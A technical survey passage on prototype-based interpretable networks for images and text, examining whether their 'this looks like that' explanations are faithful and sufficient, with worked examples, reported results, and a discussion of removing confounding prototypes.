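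Davoodi and colleagues suggest that matches can look dissimilar because an image only needs to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, even if it is far from all of them. The simplest version of the digit network works the same way. The researchers trained a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each class of animal, and it reached about 88% accuracy although its matches looked very unlike their prototypes.

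All of these studies used crowd workers. Elhadri and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 2025, report that researchers rarely test explanations with experts on real tasks because of the cost. An ornithologist might see a likeness that a Mechanical Turk worker would miss, or reject one that the worker would accept.

### True scores and false conclusions

A defender of prototype networks could reply that a mismatch with human vision makes an explanation less plausible but no less faithful. The network did give the two patches a high score and use that score, so the explanation is true even if nobody can see the likeness.

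Ma and colleagues print an example in which ProtoPool matched the head of a brown thrasher with the blue head of a barn swallow. The match looks odd, but it accurately reflects a comparison the network made. It may be useful, because it shows the viewer that the network does not measure similarity as a person would. People judged only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches similar, but for the same reason, this is not evidence that the other matches were unfaithful.

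The reply works less well for matches that look convincing. In the compression experiment, a viewer would see two similar heads and conclude that the network had recognised the bird by its markings. He would then expect the same answer for an uncompressed copy of the photograph, and he would often be wrong. Even though every number in the explanation was true, he would have misunderstood how the network reached its answer, and a faithful explanation is supposed to convey that. A user study would not detect this, because people would rate the match as good.

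People learn very little from "this looks like that" until they fill in a reason themselves, even if, as the defender could add, the viewer's conclusion is not part of the explanation. If their reason is wrong, adding the right one makes the explanation more informative and easier to test. Nauta and colleagues do this when they report that hue matters more than shape.

It is still unclear how often viewers get the reason for a match wrong. Nauta et al. found that the important features often agreed with what a person would expect from the picture, but they judged this themselves from selected prototypes. Kim et al. and Davoodi et al. asked people whether patches looked alike, but not which feature they thought had produced the match.

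## Whether the prototypes shown are enough to determine the prediction

ProtoPNet's class totals for a bird photograph depend on about 2,000 similarity scores, but an explanation typically shows ten or fewer. A viewer who understands every displayed match may therefore still be unable to tell from those matches which species the network predicts.

### Two penguins with the same best match

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. The network has five prototypes, and the table shows their scores for two images.

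| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image A | Score in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Total for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

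The network labels image A a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the best match would show the royal's beak, with a score of 8, which seems a good reason for the label. Image B has the same best match with the same score, but the network labels it an emperor penguin because the two emperor prototypes also score highly.

The numbers in the explanation of image A are all correct. The beak scored 8 and added 80 points to the royal penguin's total. But a bird with the same best match is not necessarily a royal penguin.

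### Facts that guarantee the answer

An explanation is sufficient if every input that fits the facts it gives gets the same prediction. Researchers who prove properties of models call this an abductive explanation, and they usually state the facts as pixel values. For example, they might find a set of pixels whose values guarantee the label whatever the rest of the image contains. Soria and colleagues object that finding such sets requires automated provers that use a lot of computation, and that single pixels mean little to people.

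Their alternative, the Abductive Latent Explanation, states facts about how similar the latent patches are to the prototypes. Suppose the network with encoder $f$ assigns class $c$ to image $v$. A set of facts $\mathcal{E}$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x:\quad \phi_{\mathcal{E}}\big(f(x), f(v)\big) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

Here $\kappa(x)$ is the network's prediction for image $x$, and $\phi_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the condition that $x$ fits the facts in $\mathcal{E}$. A list of every similarity score always meets this definition, so the aim is to find a short list that does.

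Soria and colleagues interpret an ordinary ProtoPNet explanation as giving the exact scores of the listed prototypes and implying that no unlisted prototype scores higher than any listed one. On this reading, the explanation in the penguin example means that the royal's beak scores 8 and every other prototype scores at most 8. Image B also fits that description, so the explanation is not sufficient.

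### Extending the list until no rival can win

Their simplest algorithm, called top-k, starts with the highest-scoring prototype and keeps adding the next highest. After each addition, every listed score is fixed, and every unlisted score can lie anywhere between zero and the lowest listed score. The algorithm then looks for the worst case. The lead of a rival class $k$ over the predicted class $c$ is

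$$h_k - h_c = \sum_j (w_{jk} - w_{jc})\, a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the score of prototype $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is its weight for class $k$. An unlisted prototype gets the highest score in its range if its weight is larger for the rival, and zero if its weight is larger for the predicted class. If the rival still cannot overtake the predicted class, the algorithm rules it out. The list is long enough once it has ruled out every rival.

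For image A, a list with only the royal's beak isn't enough to determine the prediction. In the worst case, the crests score 0 and the other three prototypes score 8, which gives the emperor 216 points and the royal penguin 120. The next prototype is the emperor's neck patch, which scores 3, so the remaining three can score at most 3 each. The worst case is then 81 points for the emperor and 95 for the royal penguin, so two prototypes are enough.

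The neck patch is evidence for the losing class, so a list of only the evidence for the winning class would have left it out. It completes the explanation because its low score limits all the scores ranked below it.

The same arithmetic suggests why lists for bird photographs become long. Suppose each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the others. If none of a rival species' ten prototypes is on the list, each could score as much as the lowest listed match. The red-bellied woodpecker's three printed scores add up to 14.8, and the lowest is 3.89. Even if these were the three highest of all 2,000 scores, a rival's ten unlisted prototypes could in principle add up to 38.9. The algorithm has to continue down the ranking until the unlisted scores are too low to change the prediction, and it must include the prototypes of every species it meets on the way.

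Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of prototypes the top-k algorithm needed.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
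| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The number of classes does not explain these differences. The car and bird datasets have nearly the same number of classes and prototypes, but the lists for birds are almost ten times as long. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the algorithm had to list about 90% of the prototypes.

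On every dataset where the network made errors, its wrong predictions needed longer lists than its correct ones. This is probably because the predicted class tends to have a smaller lead over the runner-up when the network is wrong, so more facts are needed to rule out the other classes. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of the list as a sign of uncertainty. But the lead is available without extra computation, so the length would be worth using only if it detected errors better. They also suggest that these explanations may help people understand a prediction only when it is correct. That would be a serious limitation, since users rarely know in advance which predictions are correct.

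### Ruling out impossible scores

The worst case may not correspond to any real image. It can require all ten of a rival's prototypes to score exactly at the limit while the winner's unlisted prototypes score zero, a value that ProtoPNet's similarity formula can approach but never reach. It also does not account for the positions of the prototypes in the latent space, where a patch very close to one prototype cannot also be close to another that is far from the first.

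A second algorithm uses this geometry. For a latent patch $z$ and prototypes $p_i$ and $p_j$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|d(z,p_j) - d(p_j,p_i)| \;\le\; d(z,p_i) \;\le\; d(z,p_j) + d(p_j,p_i)$$

If a patch is at a distance of 0.1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at a distance of 2 from a second, the patch must be between 1.9 and 2.1 from the second. Its similarity score for the second prototype is then between about 0.20 and 0.24, even though the explanation doesn't list that score. The algorithm adds such distances to the explanation until they guarantee the prediction, then removes any that are unnecessary.

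Each of these facts covers one prototype at one position in the grid, whereas a top-k fact gives a prototype's best score over the whole grid. The two counts are directly comparable only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the grid has a single position. On CIFAR-10, the triangle method needed 8.7 facts on average and top-k needed 41.4. On CIFAR-100, the triangle method needed 323 on a sample of images, compared with 897 for top-k. Much of the length of the top-k lists therefore seems to come from loose bounds rather than from the networks.

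The method works less well on larger grids. Correct predictions on the birds needed 671 facts on average, and wrong ones needed 98,000, which is every combination of 49 positions and 2,000 prototypes. Soria and colleagues write that wrong predictions on the pets and flowers also needed every combination. Their figures support this for pets but not for flowers, where wrong predictions needed 974 of 16,320 combinations on average.

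They also tried a tighter version that combines several distances. For example, if a patch is 3 from one prototype and 4 from another, and the two prototypes are 5 apart, the patch must lie 2.4 from a known point on the line between them. On some of the higher-resolution datasets, this version exceeded its two-day time limit.

Better bounds shorten the list, but they make the guarantee harder for a person to check. A set of 100 prototypes has 4,950 pairwise distances, and the proof may depend on many of them. A computer can confirm that nine facts determine the prediction, but someone who reads only those nine has to trust the computer.

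### Whether the short explanations are misleading

Soria and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their results support. They conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations for their networks are "misleading, or optimistic", because ten matches are usually not enough to guarantee the prediction.

The reported lengths are averages, so they do not show how many individual explanations fall short. On MNIST, the average is below ten. On the cars, it is 12.3 for correct predictions. A few very long lists can raise an average considerably, so ten matches may well be enough for many of those photographs. The claim that ten are too few is much more plausible for birds, where the average is over 200.

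A failed check also does not prove that an explanation is misleading. Under Soria and colleagues' definition, proving that requires an image that fits the stated facts but gets a different label. When the top-k algorithm rejects a list, it has found a combination of scores that would change the label, but not an image that produces those scores. The penguin counterexample also consists of invented scores. On CIFAR-10, the ten strongest matches may be enough for many images that needed about 40 under top-k, although the facts that the triangle method keeps are not necessarily among those ten. Searching for images that share an explanation but get different labels would test the claim more directly.

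In another respect, the definition is too lenient, because it assumes that the reader takes each score as exact. Very few photographs would match the woodpecker's head prototype with a score of exactly 6.499. People are more likely to remember that the head was a strong match, which is true of many more images. A guarantee that covered all of them would need an even longer list.

The most important objection is that Chen and colleagues' printed scoring sheet can accurately describe what contributed to a species' score without guaranteeing that the species wins. To guarantee that, it would have to show that nothing else could have changed the outcome. The short explanation becomes misleading when someone reads "this head looks like that head, so the bird is a red-bellied woodpecker" as a rule that would hold for other birds.

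Showing every score and weight would be enough to determine the prediction, but hardly anyone could read 2,000 scores and up to 400,000 weights. Nauta considers even the 2,000 prototypes potentially overwhelming for a user. A compromise is to compare only the two highest-scoring species. If every prototype counts only towards its own species, 20 products of a score and its weight fully account for the red-bellied woodpecker's lead over the red-cockaded woodpecker, but they do not rule out the other 198 species. Soria and colleagues mention contrastive explanations, which explain why the network chose one class rather than another, as a possible extension of their work.

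### Designs that need fewer comparisons

Some networks shorten the calculation itself. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which replaces the weighted sum with a tree of tests. Each test measures the distance between one prototype and the closest latent patch of the photograph, then converts it into a probability that the prototype's part is present. During training, every photograph follows both branches at every test, weighted by their probabilities. The probabilities along a path are multiplied to give its weight, so a path with branch probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a weight of about 0.50. The prediction is a weighted average over the ends of all the paths.

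A single path would not fully explain such an average, so Nauta and colleagues simplify the trained tree to a single path for each photograph. They tried two ways of choosing the path, and both used between three and nine tests per bird photograph, with an average of 8.3. Taking the path with the highest overall weight gave the same answer as the full tree for 99.9% of test photographs. Taking the more probable branch at each test gave the same answer for 98.7%, and accuracy fell from 82.20% to 82.07%.

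This difference affects whether the tests on the path are enough to determine the label. If the network chooses the path with the highest overall weight, the choice depends on all the other paths too, so the tests on the chosen path may not be enough to establish that it has the highest weight. If the network instead takes the more probable branch each time, any photograph with the same results on those tests follows the same path and gets the same label. The path is then a sufficient explanation with at most nine facts, each of which is only whether a probability is above one half.

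The full tree is also small. It starts with 511 prototypes for the birds, and Nauta and colleagues cut these to about 202 by removing the parts of the tree that lead only to nearly uniform predictions. Combining five trees raises accuracy to 87.2% and the maximum number of tests to 45.

A short path can still contain poor reasons. One tree separated the gray catbird from the black tern by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs were usually surrounded by sky or water. Nauta and colleagues also found that prototypes near the top of the tree were sometimes less clear, probably because one patch has to divide many species into two groups.

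Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, reduce the number of prototypes in a different way. Their network, ProtoPool, lets several species use the same prototype. As *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* explains, each species has a fixed number of slots, and each slot distributes its weight over all the prototypes. If a slot puts 0.9 of its weight on a prototype with a score of 4 and 0.1 on one with a score of 1, the slot's score is 3.7. The last layer uses the slot scores to calculate the class totals. Sharing prototypes cuts the number for the birds to 202, but Nauta's comparison counts all 202 as part of every prediction.

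PIP-Net, which Nauta also helped create, keeps a scoring sheet but makes most of it empty. Its weights cannot be negative, and training encourages zeros. Ordinary training gives little reason to remove an irrelevant weight once the network is confident. With class totals of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, the softmax already gives the leading class 98.3%. During training, PIP-Net therefore replaces each class total $t$ with

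$$o = \log(t^2 + 1)$$

which lowers the leading class's probability to about 85% in this example. The network can then still gain by reducing the weights that support the other two classes. When it classifies new photographs, it uses the plain totals.

With a ConvNeXt backbone, PIP-Net used 495 prototypes for the birds, and 99.3% of its weights were zero. An average bird photograph contained 10 relevant prototypes, four of which counted towards the predicted species. An average photograph of a cat or dog contained four, two of which counted towards the prediction. However, Nauta counted a PIP-Net prototype only if its score was above 0.1, while ProtoPNet's count of 2,000 includes every prototype, however weak its match, so comparing the counts exaggerates the difference between the two models.

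Reducing the number of prototypes can also make each one harder to interpret. Nauta gives the example of a network that sorts pictures by whether they contain a sun or a dog. If training rewards having few prototypes, the network could learn a single prototype that responds to both. To measure this problem on the birds, the researchers checked how often a prototype's ten best matches contained the same labelled body part. On training photographs, the average was 44% for ProtoPNet, 35% for ProtoPool and 13% for ProtoTree. PIP-Net reached 63% with a ResNet backbone and 92% with ConvNeXt, so a compact network can still have clear prototypes. But ProtoTree's short paths are less useful if most of the prototypes on them have no single meaning.

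### Guarantees for other similarity measures

The top-k algorithm needs only the scores and the weights, so it works with any similarity measure. The triangle method needs a true distance, and subtracting the cosine similarity from 1 does not give one because the result can violate the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it gives about 0.29 for each neighbouring pair but 1 for the outer pair, which is more than the two steps combined. In *Beyond L2*, Soria and colleagues use the angles themselves, which do obey the inequality. They also adapt the method to prototypes that each have their own spread, and to ProtoPool, which subtracts a prototype's average score over the image from its best score.

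PIP-Net allows simpler reasoning because its prototype values add up to 1 at each grid position. A value of 0.9 for one prototype therefore leaves only 0.1 for all the others together. Another method starts with every prototype that has a weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact total. It then assumes that every other prototype could score as high as 1 and adds the most important ones until no rival class can win.

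The table shows the average number of prototypes that each guarantee required. The figures marked "about" come from the percentages that Soria and colleagues report. They could not train ProtoPool successfully on the flowers or the pets.

| Network and method | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, top-k | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| Prototypes with their own spread, top-k | 95 | 257 | 63 |
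| TesNet, top-k | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| ProtoPool, top-k | 67 | | |
| PIP-Net, top-k | 18 | 135 | 131 |
| PIP-Net, starting from the predicted class | about 216 | 103 | 30 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that predictions are easiest to guarantee for networks with sparse, non-negative weights, and that PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on every dataset. The bird and flower results support the claim about PIP-Net if we use the better of its two methods for each dataset. On the pets dataset, though, TesNet seems to need only about half as many prototypes as PIP-Net.

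The two PIP-Net rows describe the same trained networks, yet their results for birds differ by a factor of about 12, so the length of a guaranteed explanation depends heavily on the method used to calculate the bounds. A better method might shorten any of these lists. Training also affects the length. The ProtoPNet for birds needed 314 prototypes here and 239 in the earlier study, although the two networks were almost equally accurate.

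For the bird photographs, PIP-Net needs an average of 18 prototypes to determine its prediction, with a standard deviation of 38, and TesNet needs 58, with a standard deviation of 156. Since the standard deviations are so large and the number of prototypes cannot be negative, most photographs probably need fewer than the average and a few need hundreds. Ten matches may therefore be enough for many of these networks' predictions.

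Soria and colleagues did not remove redundant prototypes before measuring, although this would have shortened the lists. Partly for this reason, they prefer to compare networks by the share of prototypes needed for a guarantee. By that measure, ProtoPNet does better than ProtoPool on the birds, with about 16% compared with 30.5%. But a user would have to look at 314 prototypes for ProtoPNet and only 67 for ProtoPool, so the absolute number is a better guide to whether anyone could read the explanation.

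## Prototype networks for text

Prototype networks for text use the same kind of calculation as the image networks, but their encoder turns a sentence or short document into a single vector. The explanation lists the training sentences that represent the closest prototypes.

### From a sentence to a class

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents an early example, ProSeNet, and tests it on restaurant reviews and other data. ProSeNet's encoder is an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. The similarity score is $e^{-d^2}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, and the last layer's weights cannot be negative. During training, ProSeNet regularly projects each prototype onto the encoding of the nearest training text, much as ProtoPNet does with image patches.

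For the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", ProSeNet predicts a negative rating and explains the prediction with two prototypes. The review has a similarity of 0.69 to "good food but worst service", which has a weight of 2.1 for the negative class, and 0.30 to "service is really slow", which has a weight of 1.1. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives about 1.45 and 0.33, so the first prototype contributed far more.

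ProSeNet can also shorten a prototype's text. It tests versions with words removed, keeps the one whose encoding is closest to the prototype, and sets the prototype to that encoding. On the reviews, this reduced the average length from 20.1 to 15.1 words without significantly changing accuracy. ProSeNet classified reviews as positive or negative with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for an LSTM without prototypes.

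Later networks use a pretrained language model as the encoder. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta et al., 2022) uses BART-large to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. One of its 20 prototypes represents all sentences without propaganda, because such sentences may have nothing else in common. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.75, the same as for BART-large without prototypes. A nearest-neighbour classifier using BART-large encodings scored 0.67.

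*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) uses the same number of prototypes for every class, often several hundred. With BERT-base as its encoder, the model classified the sentiment of film-review sentences with 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for BERT-base alone.

These networks compare whole texts, so they have no grid of latent patches to enlarge into a heat map. Proto-lm instead learns a weight for each word, uses the weights to combine the word vectors into one, and highlights the words with the largest weights. The weights affect the prediction, but the language model has already mixed information between the words, so the vector for "slow" may also encode "service". Proto-lm also sets the weights before it compares the text with any prototype, so it highlights the same words for every match and cannot show which words made the text resemble a particular prototype.

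A match between whole sentences could rest on topic, tone or grammar. Ming and colleagues asked people which of three prototypes was closest in sentiment to a given review. ProSeNet's closest prototype was the most popular choice for 61.8% of questions, excluding those where most people chose "none of the above". Individual participants agreed with the most popular choice 66.7% of the time. The network's matches therefore seem reasonable to people, but this does not show that the network used sentiment to make them.

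Das and colleagues found that explanations could also mislead. Without help, people correctly judged whether a sentence contained propaganda 59% of the time. When they saw ProtoTEx's prediction and its five closest examples, their accuracy rose to 84% on sentences that the network classified correctly but fell to 26% on those it got wrong.

### The wrong prototype and the wrong sentence

Das and colleagues call prototype-based explanations "faithful by design" because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*. Three of these four researchers created proto-lm, so they are partly criticising their own earlier work.

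They follow Jacovi and Goldberg in calling an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. For a prototype network, they define that reasoning as the similarities and the weights in the last layer. If $M_j$ is the input's similarity to prototype $j$ and $W_{cj}$ is that prototype's weight for class $c$, the prototype contributes $W_{cj}M_j$ to the logit of class $c$. By this standard, they find two faults in ProtoTEx and proto-lm. Both choose which prototypes to show by closeness alone, ignoring the weights. Both also represent a prototype by the nearest training text, even though that text's encoding differs from the prototype.

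Suppose a network of this kind classifies the pizza review using three prototypes, with these invented numbers:

| Prototype | Nearest training sentence | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Good pizza but a long wait" | 0.8 | 0.5 for negative | 0.4 to negative |
| B | "The staff ignored us all evening" | 0.6 | 2.0 for negative | 1.2 to negative |
| C | "Great pizza and lovely staff" | 0.4 | 2.0 for positive | 0.8 to positive |

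The negative class scores 1.6 and the positive class 0.8, so the network predicts a negative review. An explanation that shows only the closest prototype would show A, but without A the network would still predict a negative review, by 1.2 to 0.8. Without B, it would predict a positive one.

Showing B instead fixes the choice of prototype, but the sentence about the staff may still be misleading, because the network compared the review with vector B, not with the encoding of that sentence. If the review's similarity to the sentence's encoding were only 0.1, using that encoding in place of B would contribute 0.2. The negative class would then total 0.6 and lose, so the user would see a sentence that could not have produced the prediction.

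Choosing the wrong prototype undermines one of the five claims in a prototype explanation, that the matches shown are enough to determine the prediction. Showing a text that differs from the prototype undermines another, that what the user sees is what the prototype stands for. In both cases the prototype is part of the calculation but the training sentence is not, so the sentence resembles an example chosen after training.

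ProtoPNet's projection avoids the problem with the sentence by making each prototype equal to the encoding of a real training patch. It does not address the choice of prototypes. That choice matters less in ProtoPNet if the weights are nearly equal, as they were for the three matches printed for the red-bellied woodpecker. ProSeNet already had projection and non-negative weights in 2019, and its explanations show the weights.

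Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and the encoding of its text in proto-lm and ProtoTEx, on two datasets. No distance was zero, as one would expect when nothing forces the two vectors to be equal, but this doesn't show how much the difference matters. By the triangle inequality, the input's distances to the two vectors cannot differ by more than the gap between them. A small gap therefore makes the explanation only slightly inaccurate, which Jacovi and Goldberg would allow for because they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

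There is also little evidence that closeness selects the wrong prototypes. Koulogeorge and colleagues give a constructed example and one from a ProtoTEx network with five prototypes, but do not report how often the two rankings disagree. Xie and colleagues had earlier found that removing the most similar prototypes from proto-lm lowered the predicted class's score, while removing the least similar ones changed it less. Closeness may therefore be a fair guide to influence in proto-lm.

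Xie and colleagues presented that experiment as evidence of faithfulness. Koulogeorge and colleagues now reject it as evidence because it removes prototypes and never uses the training texts that make up the explanation.

### Faithful Alignment

Their remedy, Faithful Alignment, has two parts. Faithful Retrieval removes negative weights and shows the prototypes with the largest products $W_{cj}M_j$ for the predicted class. After training, Faithful Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest encoding of a training text.

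In the pizza example, Faithful Retrieval would show B. Faithful Projection would then set B equal to the encoding of the sentence about the staff, which would change the prediction to positive. The explanation would be more faithful but the prediction would be worse, so the effect on accuracy matters.

Koulogeorge and colleagues tested the remedy on proto-lm, ProtoTEx and ProtoPatient, which was originally built to predict diagnoses from clinical notes. They used up to five language models as encoders. In SST-2 and SST-5, the network classifies the sentiment of film reviews into two and five classes, respectively. In QNLI, it predicts whether a sentence answers a question, and in RTE, whether one text follows from another. In HoC, it sorts cancer research abstracts into 11 classes. The table shows accuracy before and after the remedy, averaged over the encoders tested.

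| Network | SST-2 | SST-5 | QNLI | RTE | HoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm | 91.2% → 92.5% | 51.3% → 50.3% | 88.8% → 89.2% | 72.1% → 72.0% | 57.0% → 61.7% |
| ProtoTEx | 94.0% → 93.5% | 48.1% → 47.5% | 92.3% → 88.0% | 71.7% → 64.5% | 60.8% → 58.0% |
| ProtoPatient | 91.3% → 91.3% | 52.9% → 51.8% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 70.1% → 73.9% | 93.0% → 94.5% |

They report average changes of +0.72 points for proto-lm, −2.94 for ProtoTEx and +0.64 for ProtoPatient, and conclude that accuracy falls only slightly overall. Their individual results average about −3.1 for ProtoTEx and +0.7 for ProtoPatient. The conclusion is fair for proto-lm and ProtoPatient, although more than half of proto-lm's total gain comes from one result, BERT-base on the cancer abstracts. ProtoTEx lost much more on some tasks. Its accuracy on RTE fell from 77.6% to 63.1% with BART-large, and from 66.7% to 53.0% with BERT-base,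 which is close to chance on this two-class task. With the newer encoders, ELECTRA and Llama-2-7b, it lost little on most tasks.

Koulogeorge and colleagues suggest that ProtoTEx suffers because its prototypes have no assigned class, so projection can move a prototype onto a text from the wrong class. ProtoPNet prevents this by searching only the prototype's own class.

ProtoTEx's similarity measure may also contribute. Koulogeorge and colleagues describe its $M_j$ as a raw distance, which is larger for a worse match. If the weights cannot be negative, the largest product can come from a prototype that the sentence hardly resembles. Faithful Retrieval, applied as written, would identify a large term in the sum, but it would be wrong to tell the user "this looks like that".

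Even without negative weights, a network can choose a class partly because the input does not resemble the other classes. In the pizza example, C has a weight of 2 for positive and 0 for negative. Weights of 0 and −2 would give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Removing negative weights makes the products for the predicted class easier to rank, but those products still do not explain why the other classes scored lower.

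Koulogeorge and colleagues did not measure faithfulness before and after the remedy, because they believe no existing measure applies to explanations made of whole examples. They argue from the network's design instead. Projection guarantees that the sentence shown has the same encoding as the prototype, but this guarantee covers only the steps after the encoder, and they acknowledge that the language model remains hard to interpret. They also write that they know of no unfaithful prototype networks for images, which makes sense only under their narrow definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, networks with misplaced heat maps or matches based on JPEG compression would still count as faithful.

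### Prototypes and past cases in generative models

A generative language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, so it chooses among tens of thousands of classes at every step. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, present PRISM, a family of such models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. At each step, PRISM compares its final vector $z$ with thousands of prototypes and keeps a small number of the most similar. It multiplies each of these prototypes $p_i$ by its similarity $a_i$ and adds them up. The residual $r$ is whatever part of $z$ is left over. If $W$ is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores, the logits are

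$$\ell = Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,(Wp_i)$$

For example, after "it can be fixed with a little", one prototype mainly raises the score of "bit", while another raises "love" and "care". Users also see passages from the training data close to each prototype.

The sum is exact for any set of prototypes, because the residual makes up the difference. Deleting all the prototypes and recalculating the residual would leave $Wz$ unchanged. The prototypes therefore affect the finished model's predictions mainly through training, which pulls $z$ towards them. ProtoPNet, by contrast, calculates the class scores from the similarities alone.

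How much the explanation covers thus depends on the residual. Ley and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories by removing one part of the sum at a time. The full model's loss was 1.25. Removing the prototype part raised it by about 8.1, while removing the residual raised it by 0.64, so most of the information that predicts the next token is in the prototype part. But removing the residual still nearly doubled the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 3.5 to 6.6, so a list of prototypes alone leaves out information that matters for the prediction.

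PRISM has no projection step, because Ley and colleagues treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster. Two terms in the training objective, much like those in Li and colleagues' digit network, keep the prototypes near real data. Ley and colleagues checked this by measuring the average cosine similarity between each prototype and the closest context in validation text. In the small model, the two terms raised this average from 0.18 to 0.99, with almost no increase in loss. In the larger models, it was between 0.94 and 1.00. The gap that Koulogeorge and colleagues describe therefore still exists, but it is probably small for most prototypes.

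On one dataset, the largest PRISM averaged 48.95% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.89% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. On another, it scored 47.32%, compared with 49.67%, and needed five times as much text to match the ordinary model.

Ley and colleagues also used the prototypes to rank training texts by their estimated influence on a prediction. The rankings overlapped substantially with those from EK-FAC, an approximate form of influence functions, and took about 1/470 of the computing time per query. They treat EK-FAC as a reference rather than ground truth, so the overlap is only moderate evidence that the rankings are right.

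Some models use prototypes without reasoning from cases. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) replace attention with 32 learned vectors per layer that control how information passes from earlier words to later ones. They call these vectors prototypes and report that some represent concepts people can name, such as "woman". But the vectors do not stand for training examples, so matching one is not a comparison with a known case. The model's perplexity was 29.5, worse than the 25.8 of a similar model with ordinary attention, although its writing fared better when judged by a language model.

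*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) describes a system in which language models extract the relevant factors from past cases and a symbolic method reasons from them. On synthetic credit card applications, the system beat the baseline only when the new case had a richer set of factors. This result concerns the quality of the decisions, not the faithfulness of the explanations. People may be able to follow the symbolic step, but they would still need an explanation of why the language model chose the factors it starts from.

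## What happens when prototypes are removed or corrected

A user who finds that a network treats a prototype of open water as evidence for a seabird will probably want to delete that prototype. Deleting it also tests the explanation. If the network uses the prototype to calculate the class scores, deleting it has to change those scores, and the user can work out by how much from the numbers in the explanation.

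### Deleting one of two prototypes

Deleting prototype $j$ means setting its weights to zero. If $s_j$ is its similarity score for a photograph and $w_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$, the logit of class $k$ changes by

$$\Delta v_k = -\,w_{kj}\,s_j$$

Suppose a network has only two prototypes and receives a photograph of an albatross over the sea. One prototype shows open water and belongs to the auklet, a small seabird. It scores 4 and has a weight of 1 for the auklet and −0.5 for the albatross. The other shows an albatross's head. It scores 3 and has a weight of 1 for the albatross and 0 for the auklet. The auklet's logit is 4 and the albatross's is 3 − 2 = 1, so the network wrongly classifies the bird as an auklet, with a probability of about 95%. Deleting the water prototype lowers the auklet's logit to 0 and raises the albatross's to 3, so the network classifies the bird as an albatross,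 again with a probability of about 95%.

PIP-Net has no negative weights, so deleting one of its prototypes can lower scores but never raise them. Its explanations list only the prototypes whose weight exceeds a threshold, according to *Personalized Interpretability*. Unlisted prototypes can therefore still contribute to the scores after every listed one is deleted.

The deletion, like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's test of their concepts, mostly checks the arithmetic. It does not show that the network has stopped using water. If the latent patch over the albatross's head also encodes some of the surrounding sea, part of the head's score of 3 still comes from water.

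### Why the unwanted feature can come back

Retraining makes this problem worse. Suppose a researcher deletes the water prototype and retrains the whole network on the same photographs. Water still helps distinguish auklets from other species, so training still favors an encoder that records it. The encoder can mix information about the water into the latent patch over an auklet's breast, where another prototype responds to it. The new explanation shows a breast, but the network still relies on water, and the user is now less likely to notice.

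A confounder is a feature that accompanies a class in the training data but does not reliably indicate that class elsewhere. The automatic pruning that Chen and colleagues use to remove background prototypes misses any confounder tied to a single class.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents a correction method called ProtoPDebug and examines why simply deleting prototypes can fail. The researchers put a coloured square in every training photograph of certain species and gave each species two prototypes. For one species, both prototypes learned the square, so deleting them would have left the network with no prototype for recognising that bird. When the researchers added a penalty to push the two prototypes apart, one still learned the square and the other learned nothing useful. A network that can already identify a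 species by its square gains little accuracy during training from learning other features, such as the beak.

### Marking the relevant pixels

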